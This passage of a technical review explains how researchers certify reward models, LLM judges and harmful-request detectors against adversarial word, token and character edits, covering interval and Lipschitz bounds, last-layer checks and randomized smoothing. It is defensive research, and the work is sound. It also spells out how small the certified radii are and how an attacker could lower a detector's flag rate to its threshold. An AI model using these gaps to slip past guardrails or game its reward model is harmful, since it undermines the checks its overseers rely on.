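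| Layers | Distance to nearest word that changes the verdict | Radius certified by linear bounds | Share of upper bound | Radius certified by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7% | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The three models were equally accurate, at about 91.5%, and their upper bounds hardly differ, but adding a second layer cuts the certified radius by more than two thirds, and adding a third halves what remains. With plain intervals, the radius shrinks by a factor of about 1,400 and then by another factor of 300. The percentages probably overstate the gap between the certified radius and the true one, since a point between the words, corresponding to no word, might change the verdict at a shorter distance. The decline was gentler on the shorter film-review sentences, from 69% to 50% to 29%. Allowing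 a second word to move shrinks the radii further, to 0.035 for the three-layer Yelp model.

By a rough count, the three-layer model has 1.6 million weights apart from its word vectors, and the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* has about 45,000 times as many. Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, because they considered it too hard to verify tightly at the time. They also removed part of the standard normalization step from their own models to get tighter bounds.

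Researchers have since tried other shapes, such as zonotopes, which are slanted boxes that record some of the dependence between coordinates. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention a verifier by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) that uses zonotopes to cover synonym substitutions in transformers. Better shapes have not solved the problem of scale. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) still describes errors as accumulating across attention layers until the bounds are too loose to be informative. Exact verification does not solve this problem either, because it is NP-hard, as noted earlier.

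### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

Intervals and linear bounds require a new calculation for every text. A Lipschitz constant L is a property of the whole network. As with the Lipschitz robustness described earlier, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L × r, but here the limit holds between any two inputs. A developer who knows L can read a certificate off an ordinary run of the model. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of ten years of this work, give the formula for a classifier with ℓ₂ distances:

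certified radius = (highest class score − second-highest class score) / (√2 × L).

If the two scores are 4 and 1, the verdict holds for every input within a radius of 2.12 when L is 1 and 0.021 when L is 100.

For a reward model, the limit of L × r on the change in reward is itself the guarantee, and the reward does not need a fixed range. The certificate requires almost no computation beyond the score, so a useful value of L would avoid the billions of extra passes that sampling would require during training.

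Finding a small L is difficult. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLU has a constant of 1, and a linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Fifty layers that each stretch vectors by a factor of at most 1.5 give a bound of about 640 million. The true constant may be far smaller, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most.

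Developers therefore try to build networks in which every layer has a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this. One adds a penalty to the training loss, which in practice only brings the constant close to 1. Another computes the weights with a formula whose result always satisfies the limit, and a third restricts the optimizer to weights that satisfy it. Training also has to reward a large margin between the scores, because otherwise the certificates are valid but close to zero.

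### Why attention has no global constant

Standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. Take three positions with one-number inputs x, t and −t, and set all the layer's weights to 1. At the first position, the attention scores are x², xt and −xt. When x is 0, all three scores are 0, the weights are equal, and the output is 0. A small increase in x shifts weight from −t to t, and the output grows at a rate of

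(1 + 2t²)/3.

The rate is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Whatever L someone proposes, a large enough t exceeds it.

A transformer's sensitivity to text still has a finite bound, because a finite vocabulary limits the size of the word vectors. But that bound depends on how large the values inside the network can become, and it may be enormous. Researchers have also redesigned attention. Brau and colleagues describe a version that replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance, which does have a Lipschitz constant, although the known bound gets worse for longer sequences. Another design replaces each part of the transformer with a Lipschitz substitute, using cosine similarity for the comparisons.

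### A Lipschitz constant for edit distance

All these distances are between vectors, but the attacker edits text. Interval methods handle text edits by enclosing the vectors of the permitted words in a box, but this fails when edits are unrestricted. If any character can replace any other, the box at every position has to include the whole alphabet, so together the boxes cover every text of that length. Insertions and deletions also change the length, so the boxes no longer line up with the characters in the edited text.

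Abad Rocamora and colleagues' method, LipsLev, measures the network's sensitivity directly in edits. Inside the network, they use a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. Substituting one vector for another costs the distance between them, while inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. They prove that one edit can change the gap between two class scores by at most

G = ‖w_y − w_y′‖ × M(K₁) × … × M(K_l) × M(E).

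The first factor compares the final-layer weights of the two classes. M(E) is the most that one edit can change the sequence of character vectors. Each M(K) is the sum of the norms of a convolutional layer's weight matrices, one for each position in its window. A sum is necessary because a layer that reads ten characters at a time reads each character in ten different windows. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all rival classes, of the score gap divided by G and rounded down.

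Training divides each layer by its constant, so the total is at most 1. Without this step, a model for short film-review sentences reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but none of its verdicts could be certified. With it, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, not far above the 55.7% that a model gets by always giving the same answer.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tested every text one edit away from the original, up to 85,686 for one news item. On AG-News, 62.07% of items were robust to any single edit, so the 38.80% that LipsLev certified leaves out more than a third of the robust items. An adapted interval method certified only 29.10%. LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit. On the same models, LipsLev certified far more news items than *RS-Del*, which gets its certificates from random deletions, but fewer film-review sentences.

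These results come from networks with one convolutional layer, and adding layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy. Transformers would also need a constant for the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Editing one character can change how a whole word splits, so it may become several token edits.

### A bound of 10^264

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the Lipschitz constant of a real language model small throughout training. They limited the spectral norm of every weight matrix after each training step and removed the usual layer normalization. They took a weighted average of each block's input and output, (N − 1)/N × x + (1/N) × block(x), where N is the number of layers, instead of adding the two. They also divided attention scores by the vector dimension d instead of the usual √d.

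Their calculation first finds the largest values each layer can produce, because the bound for attention depends on them. It then moves up the network. If the constant before a block is L and the block's own constant is B, the constant afterwards is at most

(1 − α)L + αLB,

where α is the block's share of the average. This stays at L when B is 1, but it compounds quickly when B is much larger.

The results on small networks were encouraging. A three-layer transformer trained on Shakespeare had a bound below 2 and predicted the next token with 60% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a simple network with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% accuracy of one with a bound of 7,618.8, and fooling it took larger changes to the images.

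The results were very different at 145 million parameters. The unconstrained baseline predicted 39.4% of tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 21.2% for a model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 and 36.5% for one with a bound of 10^110. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training data. At that bound, a ten-point lead of one output over another would certify a radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶³. No two words have vectors that close together, so the certificate would not cover even a single edit.

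10^264 is an upper bound, and the model is almost certainly much less sensitive than that. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, while the baseline's was 148,480. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case, and they mention tighter ways to calculate the bound that they did not try. Evaluators may also be easier to constrain than general language models, since sorting prompts into two classes takes less detail than predicting every next word, but nobody seems to have tested this at scale.

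Brau and colleagues wrote in an October 2026 review that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They considered Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

### Verifying only the last layer

Kezins and colleagues avoid the problem of depth by leaving out almost all of the network. Their guardrail classifiers end in a simple step that turns the last hidden state h, a vector with d coordinates, into a harmfulness score σ(w·h + c). They verify only this step. For a box of hidden states in which coordinate i runs from ℓᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest value before σ is

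z_min = Σ min(wᵢℓᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + c.

If σ(z_min) is above the threshold τ, the classifier flags every point in the box. With weights (2, −1), c = 0, and a box from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and 0 to 1 in the second, z_min is 2 − 1 = 1 and the lowest score is 0.73. This calculation is exact, unlike interval propagation through many layers, because the step is linear and σ is increasing. It is fast for a model of any size. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* also ends in a linear layer, so the same formula with max in place of min would give the highest reward in a box.

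To represent harmful content with boxes, Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through each of three classifiers they had trained and drew boxes around the resulting hidden states. They first rotated the axes so that the boxes would fit closely, and tried both one large box and several smaller ones around clusters. Every configuration failed for all three classifiers, meaning it contained points the classifier would not flag.

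They also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the same hidden states. Since the last step is linear, each distribution in the mixture, with mean μ and covariance Σ, gives a normal distribution of z with mean w·μ + c and variance wᵀΣw. The certified coverage is the share of that distribution of z above σ⁻¹(τ). The balanced threshold in the table gives the best trade-off between missed harmful texts and false alarms, while the cautious threshold is low enough to catch all 100 harmful test texts.

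| Classifier built on | Test accuracy | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.5% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 90.0% | 55% | 100% |

The least accurate classifier has the highest coverage at the balanced threshold, so coverage is a poor guide to which classifier to deploy. The figures for the cautious threshold look better than they are, because the reported precision implies that BERT also flags 59 of 100 harmless texts at that threshold, and GPT-2 flags 83.

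The failed boxes provide limited information because some of the toxic texts used to draw them already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below any of the thresholds. A box around a text that the classifier misses has to fail, and running the classifier on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same misses. A successful box would also have had limited meaning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back, so most new toxic content would have fallen outside it.

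None of this certifies a particular text against edits. A point in a failed box may not correspond to any text someone could write, and Kezins and colleagues note that they cannot convert such points back into prompts. A certified box guarantees a flag for every hidden state inside it, but changing one word of a harmful prompt could move its hidden state outside the box. Ruling this out would require bounding the hidden states of all permitted edits, which means computing bounds through every layer below the last one.

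## How does randomly masking or deleting words produce a guarantee?

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem of depth because it uses only the evaluator's average score or majority verdict over many copies of a text, each with random words hidden or removed. Two texts that differ by a few words have many of these copies in common, and the evaluator gives identical copies the same result, however many layers it has. Calculating the proportion of shared copies is therefore enough to get a certificate.

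### The masking bound

Suppose the smoothing step replaces each word with a blank, independently, with probability b. The evaluator gives each masked copy z a score f(z) between 0 and 1. For a classifier, f(z) is 1 if it returns the verdict in question and 0 otherwise. The smoothed score g(x) is the average of f over all masked copies of x, weighted by each copy's probability, and p is the smoothed score of the original text.

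Let x′ be a text of the same length that differs from x in d words, and blank out the same positions in both. With probability b^d the blanks cover all d differing words, and the two copies are identical. Otherwise at least one difference is still visible, and f could be 1 on the copy of x and 0 on the copy of x′. This happens with probability 1 − b^d, so

g(x′) ≥ p − (1 − b^d).

Take a text that the evaluator flags in 99% of its copies, and let the majority decide, so the threshold τ is 0.5.

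| Words changed | Lowest possible score, b = 0.9 | Lowest possible score, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0 |

The certified radius is the largest number of words d for which b^d ≥ 1 + τ − p, where b is the masking rate. This gives six words for b = 0.9 and zero for b = 0.1. The radius for b = 0.9 is still six when p = 1, so the masking rate limits the radius however reliable the evaluator is.

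Chen and colleagues show that this bound is the best possible when only p is known. They treat the worst case as a packing problem, choosing which copies of x an imaginary evaluator flags so that the flagged copies have total probability p and are as rare as possible among the copies of x′. They first choose the copies that show at least one of the d original words, because x′ can never produce them. These copies have total probability 1 − b^d, and the remaining p − (1 − b^d) must come from copies that both texts produce equally often. An evaluator could behave exactly this way, so a better bound would need more information about the real one. For the same p and rate, except at extreme rates, replacing words with random other words gives a radius at least as large as replacing them with blanks, but the advantage disappears as the vocabulary grows.

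A high masking rate also hides the evidence the evaluator needs. K is the smallest number of words whose removal makes a harmful request harmless. The blanks cover all K of them with probability b^K, and an accurate evaluator then has nothing to flag, so p can be at most 1 − b^K. If K is 2 and b is 0.9, p is at most 0.19 and a majority vote misses the request. Combined with the masking bound, this limit means that a majority vote can give a guarantee only if b^d − b^K ≥ 0.5. For one changed word, no masking rate satisfies this unless K is at least 5. Chen and colleagues' detectors avoid this limit by using a threshold far below one half, which about five flagged copies in 100,000 are enough to meet.

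### Estimating the smoothed score

A 40-word text has more than a trillion possible masks, so developers estimate p from a random sample. They count how many of n masked copies receive the verdict, then calculate a lower confidence bound, usually the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is roughly the lowest value of p at which a count at least that high would have a probability of at least α. The guaranteed score rises with p, so using the lower bound instead of p gives a certificate that is still valid, though perhaps smaller.

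If 3,960 of 4,000 copies (99%) agree and α = 5%, the lower bound is about 0.987, and the radius in the example stays at six. If all n copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), which is 0.9993 for 4,000 copies but only 0.942 for 50. The bound for 50 copies reduces the radius to five.

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues draw 1,000 copies to choose the verdict and then a separate 4,000 to calculate the bound, so that a lucky first sample cannot also inflate the bound. If the two samples give different verdicts, they report a radius of zero. *RS-Del* describes a system that gives no answer when the lower bound is below the threshold.

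### What the certificate covers

The guarantee covers only g, the smoothed evaluator. The original evaluator f may still change its verdict after a single edit, because the proof allows for the worst possible verdict on every copy the two texts don't share. A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to use g's vote in production, which takes many runs of the model for each verdict.

The deployed vote only estimates g. Suppose six edits lower the smoothed score in the example to 0.52. A vote among 1,000 fresh copies would then give the wrong verdict about 8% of the time, even though the certificate is valid. Using more copies reduces this error, as does declining to answer when the vote is close.

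The proof works for any f, but a model trained only on whole texts tends to perform badly on altered ones, so developers usually fine-tune it on randomly altered texts first. Wu, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this training on a search engine built on BERT, using mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant document is always at the top and 0.5 if it is always second. The original ranker scored 0.443. Smoothing alone reduced the score to 0.226, while smoothing after training on altered documents gave 0.364.

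Since the method needs only the model's outputs, a developer can also smooth a judge that runs behind another company's interface, which isn't possible with interval certificates. But the developer may not be able to retrain that judge, in which case p depends on how well it already handles missing words.

### From synonyms to masks

The earliest of these methods for text, SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), uses synonyms instead of blanks. Each word has a set of similar words, and smoothing replaces it with a random member of its set. Swapping a word for a synonym changes the set from which the replacements come, but the old and new sets overlap. If each has 20 members and they share 18, the overlap is 0.9. The overlaps for several changed words multiply, just as the factors of b do in masking:

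g(x′) ≥ p − (1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_d).

This certificate can cover a text in which the attacker changes every word, provided that every replacement comes from the synonym table. It doesn't cover replacements from outside the table. If the new word's set doesn't overlap with the old word's set, the bound guarantees nothing.

Replacing words with blanks removes this restriction because every word, whatever its meaning, has the same chance of being replaced. RanMASK, a 2023 method by Zeng, Xu and colleagues, masks a fixed share of the words and certifies against any substitution of up to a given number of words. Fixing the number of blanks makes the probability of masking all the differing words slightly different from b^d, but the reasoning is the same.

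Masking still cannot handle insertions. Suppose "the bridge is safe today" becomes "the old bridge is safe today". Every masked copy of the first sentence has five positions and every masked copy of the second has six, so no copy of one matches a copy of the other. The shared portion is zero, and the proof fails at the first step. Random deletion solves this by removing the position along with the word.

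### Why deletion alone is enough

*RS-Del* uses only random deletions, yet its certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. The random edits can differ from the attacker's as long as the original and altered texts produce enough identical copies. Deletion can produce them because removing words from two similar texts can leave the same words in both.

The proof uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. For "the bridge is safe today" and "the old bridge is closed", it is "the bridge is". The number of remaining words is a in the original text ("safe" and "today", so a = 2) and c in the altered text ("old" and "closed", so c = 2). The smoothed score of the common subsequence on its own is q.

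Random deletion removes all a extra words from the original with probability b^a, where b is now the deletion rate. What remains is a random copy of "the bridge is", and such copies have an average score of q. The rest of the time the score is at most 1, so p ≤ b^a × q + (1 − b^a). Rearranged, this gives

q ≥ (p − 1 + b^a) / b^a.

In the same way, deletion removes all c extra words from the altered text with probability b^c. The rest of the time the score is at least 0, so g(x′) ≥ b^c × q. Combining the two inequalities gives

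g(x′) ≥ b^(c − a) × (p − 1 + b^a).

With p = 0.99 and b = 0.9, the altered sentence scores at least 0.80.

A substitution adds one to both a and c, an insertion adds one to c, and a deletion adds one to a. This gives a different guarantee for each kind of attacker, again with p = 0.99, b = 0.9 and a majority vote:

| Edits the attacker can make to the original | Guaranteed score after r edits | Certified radius |
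|---|---|---|
| substitutions only | p − (1 − b^r) | 6 |
| insertions only | b^r × p | 6 |
| deletions only | 1 − (1 − p)/b^r | 37 |
| any mix of the three | p − (1 − b^r) | 6 |

Deletions have little effect because the evaluator has already proved reliable on copies with most of the words missing. Substitutions are the worst case, so the last row has the same formula as the masking bound. Switching from masking to deletion, with the same p and the same rate, therefore extends the certificate to insertions and deletions without reducing the radius.

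Unlike the masking bound, the deletion bound is not the best possible. It counts only copies that come from one particular common subsequence, but two texts can produce identical copies in other ways, for instance when a word occurs several times. The true radius may therefore be larger than the certified one. *RS-Del* explains that the standard method for finding the exact worst case is intractable for edit distance.

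### How many words can the evaluator do without?

*RS-Del* tests the method on a malware detector that reads a program as a sequence of bytes. The table compares the median certified radii on one dataset with the largest radii the formula permits with a majority vote. Without smoothing, the detector is 98.9% accurate.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Largest possible radius | Median certified radius |
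|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 | 688 |

At every deletion rate, the typical file gets almost the largest radius possible at that rate, so the rate determines the radius. The detector can tolerate such high rates because programs are long. A file of 250,000 bytes still has about 1,250 left after 99.5% deletion, while a 40-word news item would usually have no words left. At the 99.5% rate, the median certified radius is only 0.06% of the file's length. Radii this small can still matter in practice, because in a sample of programs, 83% of the matches found by a widely used set of hand-written detection rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

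The same paper tunes the threshold to favour one class. A malware detector has little need to guarantee that harmless programs stay classified as harmless, so it can flag a file when well under half of its copies are classified as malicious. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes with no loss of accuracy. A radius that large requires a threshold of about 5% of copies or lower, according to the formula. A guardrail classifier also needs the guarantee mainly for harmful inputs.

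CERT-ED brings random deletion to written language and to tasks with more than two classes. With several classes, the leading one can win without a majority, and the radius then depends on its lead over the runner-up. If their smoothed scores are p₁ and p₂, r edits can lower the first by at most 1 − b^r and raise the second by the same amount. The verdict holds as long as

p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − b^r).

At b = 0.9, a class with 50% of the votes gets a radius of one if the runner-up has 20%. A rule that required a majority after the edit would give the same class a radius of zero.

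Huang, Marchant and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, using the same base model for both. On the four datasets with longer texts, deletion was 0.2 to 2.0 percentage points more accurate and its median radius was at least as large, even though its certificate covers more kinds of edits. It was also about three times faster because, unlike masking, it shortens the text the model processes. Masking was 0.6 points more accurate on the short AG-News items. The researchers suggest that the length of a short text carries some information, which is lost when words are deleted rather than masked.

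### A deletion rate that depends on length

A rate that suits a 230-word film review leaves too little of a short one and more than necessary of a long one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, a paper from November 2025, set the rate according to the length n of the text:

deletion rate = max(b₀, 1 − k/n).

Here b₀ is the minimum deletion rate, and k is the average number of words left after deleting at that rate from a text of average length. For film reviews with b₀ = 90%, k is 23. On average, a 100-word review keeps about 10 words, and reviews of 230 and 1,000 words both keep 23. For the 1,000-word review, that means a deletion rate of 97.7%.

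A varying rate complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts a word also raises the rate slightly. The original and altered texts can still produce the same copy, but not with the probabilities the fixed-rate proof assumes. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues again turn this into a packing problem, in which the worst possible evaluator gives the right verdict on the copies whose probability falls most. The bound depends only on the observed scores and the lengths of the two texts and their common subsequence. The certification program tries every mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to one edit, then two, and so on, until some mix could change the verdict. These checks take less than 5% of the running time, and running the model takes nearly all the rest.

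A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to search for the best number of words to keep in each group. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa base, a small pretrained language model, using 1,000 copies to choose each verdict and 4,000 to certify it at 95% confidence. The four tasks were predicting the star ratings (one to five) of Yelp reviews, judging whether IMDB film reviews are positive, detecting spam, and detecting unreliable news. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered texts, then the mean certified radius in words, counting misjudged texts as zero.

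| Task | No smoothing | Fixed rate of 90% (CERT-ED) | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp stars | 69.25% | 58.57%, 0.75 | 56.98%, 0.99 | 56.22%, 0.77 |
| IMDB sentiment | 93.48% | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| Spam | 98.02% | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 99.16% | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

(One table in the paper swaps some of the dataset names. The labels here follow a second table, which has the same figures under the right names.)

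The length rule raises the mean radius by 14% to 32% over the fixed rate and lowers accuracy only slightly, except on Yelp, where it falls by 1.6 points. The searched rates more than double the radius for spam and unreliable news but increase it much less for reviews. Under five existing attacks, AdaptDel did about as well as the fixed rate, so the larger certificates brought no visible gain against those attacks.

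The Yelp results are probably the most relevant to LLM judges, which often grade on a short scale. Distinguishing a four-star review from a five-star one takes more detail than distinguishing praise from complaint, and smoothing lowers accuracy by more than ten points while certifying a mean radius of less than one word. Raising the minimum rate from 50% to 95% lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on film reviews but by only 0.5 points on spam, presumably because signs of spam occur throughout a message.

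### Smoothing a score

All the results so far are for models that output a class, but reward models output a score. None of these papers tests smoothing on a reward model, so the formulas below for rewards and pairs of answers are derivations from the published bounds.

The masking and deletion proofs work for any f between 0 and 1. Applying them to 1 − f as well gives an upper limit, so for r edits of any kind under random deletion,

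p − (1 − b^r) ≤ g(x′) ≤ p + (1 − b^r).

For a reward that runs from A to B, r edits can change the smoothed reward by at most (B − A)(1 − b^r). On a scale from 1 to 10 with b = 0.9, one edit can move it by at most 0.9 points and three edits by at most 2.44. This is the bounded score change described earlier, and it includes a limit on unearned increases. The limit is the same for every text and never more than (B − A)(1 − b) per edit. Smoothing therefore gives any network a Lipschitz constant for edit distance, even a transformer with no useful constant of its own.

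The limit also applies to edits that should change the score. With b = 0.9, a smoothed grader that scores answers from 0 to 1 can never score "5/2" more than 0.1 higher than "5/3". Lowering b to 0.1 allows a gap of up to 0.9, but then one harmless edit could move the score by as much.

A developer first has to clip or transform unbounded rewards. Clipping gives all answers above the upper limit the same score, while a function such as σ shrinks the differences between scores at both ends. Clopper–Pearson applies to yes-or-no verdicts, so estimating an average score requires a different method. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of the sample average minus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). With 4,000 copies (n = 4,000) and 95% confidence (α = 0.05), the bound is 0.019 below the sample average.

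### Smoothing a preference

One way to certify a preference between two answers is to smooth each answer's score separately. The order is safe if the better answer's lead exceeds the largest reduction the edits could cause. For scores between 0 and 1, that maximum is 1 − b^r for r edits to the worse answer alone and 2(1 − b^r) for r edits to each answer. With b = 0.9, a lead of 0.51 certifies the preference against up to six edits to the worse answer alone, or up to two to each.

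The other way is to smooth the comparison itself. The evaluator compares randomly shortened copies of the two answers, and p is the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. Each comparison is a yes-or-no verdict, so the classification bound applies directly, with r now counting the edits to both answers together. A first answer that wins 99% of the comparisons at b = 0.9 keeps its majority after any six edits. This also works for reward models with no fixed range, because each vote depends only on which score is higher. However, majority votes can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, which is a problem for training algorithms that need a number for each answer.

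In either case, smoothing only has to alter the text that the attacker can change. The proofs compare copies at the places where the two inputs differ, so the question and the grading criteria can stay intact if the attacker cannot change them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues apply random substitutions only to the documents in their search engine, not to the query. For an LLM judge, leaving the question and criteria intact should help keep p high, since the judge always sees them in full.

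### Smoothing a ranking

CertDR, a method by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, guarantees that synonym substitutions cannot lift any document from below position K into the top K. A document's smoothed relevance score is its average score over copies in which random similar words replace the originals, as in SAFER. Synonym substitutions can raise this smoothed score by at most the overlap term 1 − o₁ × o₂ × …, taken over all the words of the document.

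Checking every document separately would take many runs of the model, but the order of the ranking makes this unnecessary. No document below position K scores higher than the one at K + 1. The top K is therefore safe if

score at K − score at K + 1 > largest o among the documents below K.

The program has to estimate only two smoothed scores, and it can look up the overlaps in the synonym table. Wu, Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 copies and allow for a sampling error of 0.086, so a certificate requires a clear gap between the two documents' smoothed scores.

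Most rankings don't have a robustness certificate. On 200 queries over long web documents, the BERT ranker got a certificate for the top position on 15.5% of queries and for the top ten on 3.0%. On short passages, the figures were 14.0% and 9.5%. The share tends to fall as the certificate covers more of the top positions, probably because documents further down the list have more similar scores.

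A reward model that picks the best of several answers needs the certificate for K = 1. If words are randomly deleted instead of replaced with synonyms, and scores lie between 0 and 1, the best answer stays first after r edits to each of the others when its lead over the second exceeds 1 − b^r. At b = 0.9, a certificate against even one edit requires a lead of more than 0.1. Answers from the same policy to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so many of these choices would probably get no certificate.

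## How large are the guarantees achieved on large language models?

Researchers have also applied smoothing to models far larger than the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers used in most of those experiments. The best-supported result so far is a certified radius of about two tokens for a GPT-4o detector of harmful requests. Newer papers report mean radii of up to 15.2 tokens at their recommended settings, but their published proofs support only much smaller radii.

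### Two tokens with GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues certified detectors on 50 short requests from AdvBench. They made a million noisy copies of each request, replacing each token with a probability of 10% with either a blank or a random token. A diffusion language model, which learns to restore corrupted text, repaired each copy, and a general language model with a special prompt labeled the result "safe" or "unsafe". From these labels, they calculated a lower bound, at 99% confidence, on the share of noisy copies that would be flagged as unsafe.

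The repair comes after the noise, so the proof treats it as part of the evaluator. A bad repair can shrink the radius but cannot invalidate the certificate. These are the mean radii:

| Detector | Random tokens (tokens) | Blanks (tokens) | Random characters (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.02 | 2.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.54 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.86 | 1.92 | 3.24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.02 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
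| Annotated ceiling (K − 1) | 2.12 | 2.12 | 4.04 |

The last column uses the noise from SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence that changes random characters, so its radii count character substitutions.

The radius depends heavily on which model does the repairs. When Vicuna or Llama-3 did them, every radius fell to zero, because these models often repeated their instructions or wrote something irrelevant. GPT-4o's repairs raised the Llama-3 detector's mean radius from 1.82 to 2.76 tokens, above the ceiling. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the critical words are removed. The larger radius therefore probably includes some harmless texts that the detector flags.

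### A threshold of five copies in 100,000

All these certificates depend on an unusually low threshold. The smoothed detector flags a request if the base detector flags at least 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ of the request's noisy copies, or about five in 100,000. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold by running the base detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each harmless prompt in a set. When the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the 99% upper bound on the true false-alarm rate for that prompt is 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), which is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

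By the masking formula, a radius of d tokens requires a flagged share p of at least 1 + τ − b^d, where τ is the threshold and b the noise rate. With b = 0.1, the requirement rises quickly:

| Radius | Flagged share needed, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Flagged share needed, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.005% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.005% | impossible |
| 3 | 99.905% | impossible |
| 4 | 99.995% | impossible |
| 5 | impossible | impossible |

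No finite sample can prove that a detector flags exactly 100% of copies, so at τ = 0.1 even a perfect detector gets a radius of zero. For blanks, the measured mean radius across the Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-4o detectors is 1.64 at the original threshold, 1.15 at 0.001, 0.89 at 0.01, and zero at 0.1 and 0.5. Random tokens give nearly the same figures. The radii are small even though these detectors flag about 95% of the noisy copies, because one changed token is visible in 90% of copies and the proof has to assume the worst case for all of them.

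The low threshold also means that a production system must check many noisy copies of each request. Suppose an attacker edits a harmful request so that the chance of each noisy copy being flagged falls to exactly the threshold, which the certificate allows. A system that checks 1,000 copies then has a 95% chance of seeing no flag. It needs about 100,000 copies to reduce that chance to 1%.

The other difficulty is false alarms. At this threshold, a detector that wrongly flags just one in 1,000 noisy copies of a harmless prompt would flag the prompt itself, even though that error rate would usually count as excellent. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold on the same harmless prompts they used to check it, and they point out that the result doesn't establish a false-positive rate for other prompts.

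Using fewer samples has a modest effect on the guarantees. When the bounds are recalculated for 100,000 copies per request instead of a million, the mean radius for blanks stays at 1.64. With 10,000 copies, it falls to 1.39.

### Padded prompts and repeated prompts

Chen and colleagues report larger radii when an attacker can change only part of the input. They keep the first ten tokens of a request fixed and free of noise, append 20 repetitions of a padding string, and apply noise to the padding and the rest of the request. With 25% noise, a Llama-3-8B detector reaches a mean radius of 6.41 substitutions when the noise replaces tokens with random ones and 6.57 when it replaces them with blanks.

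These radii are close to the largest that the formula permits for blanks at the same threshold:

| Noise rate | Largest possible radius, blanks | Mean radius, blanks | Mean radius, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3.87 | 3.72 |
| 25% | 7 | 6.57 | 6.41 |
| 50% | 14 | 12.35 | 11.47 |

The noise rate therefore accounts for most of the radius, as it did for the malware detector in *RS-Del*. The ten fixed tokens at the start probably contain enough of most requests for the detector to recognize them. At 100% noise the radius becomes infinite, because the verdict then depends only on those ten tokens. Such a detector would ignore even a suffix that made the request harmless. The certificate covers only substitutions within the padded region, not suffixes of arbitrary length.

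The certificates don't keep up with the annotated ceiling, which rises to 14.60 tokens when a request appears five times in one prompt. The figures are for the Llama-3-8B detector with 25% noise:

| Times repeated | Annotated ceiling | Most this noise allows, random tokens | Certified, random tokens | Certified, blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 2.10 | 1.06 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 5.24 | 4.54 | 3.26 | 4.20 |
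| 3 | 8.36 | 6.16 | 5.34 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 14.60 | 7.96 | 6.62 | 6.84 |

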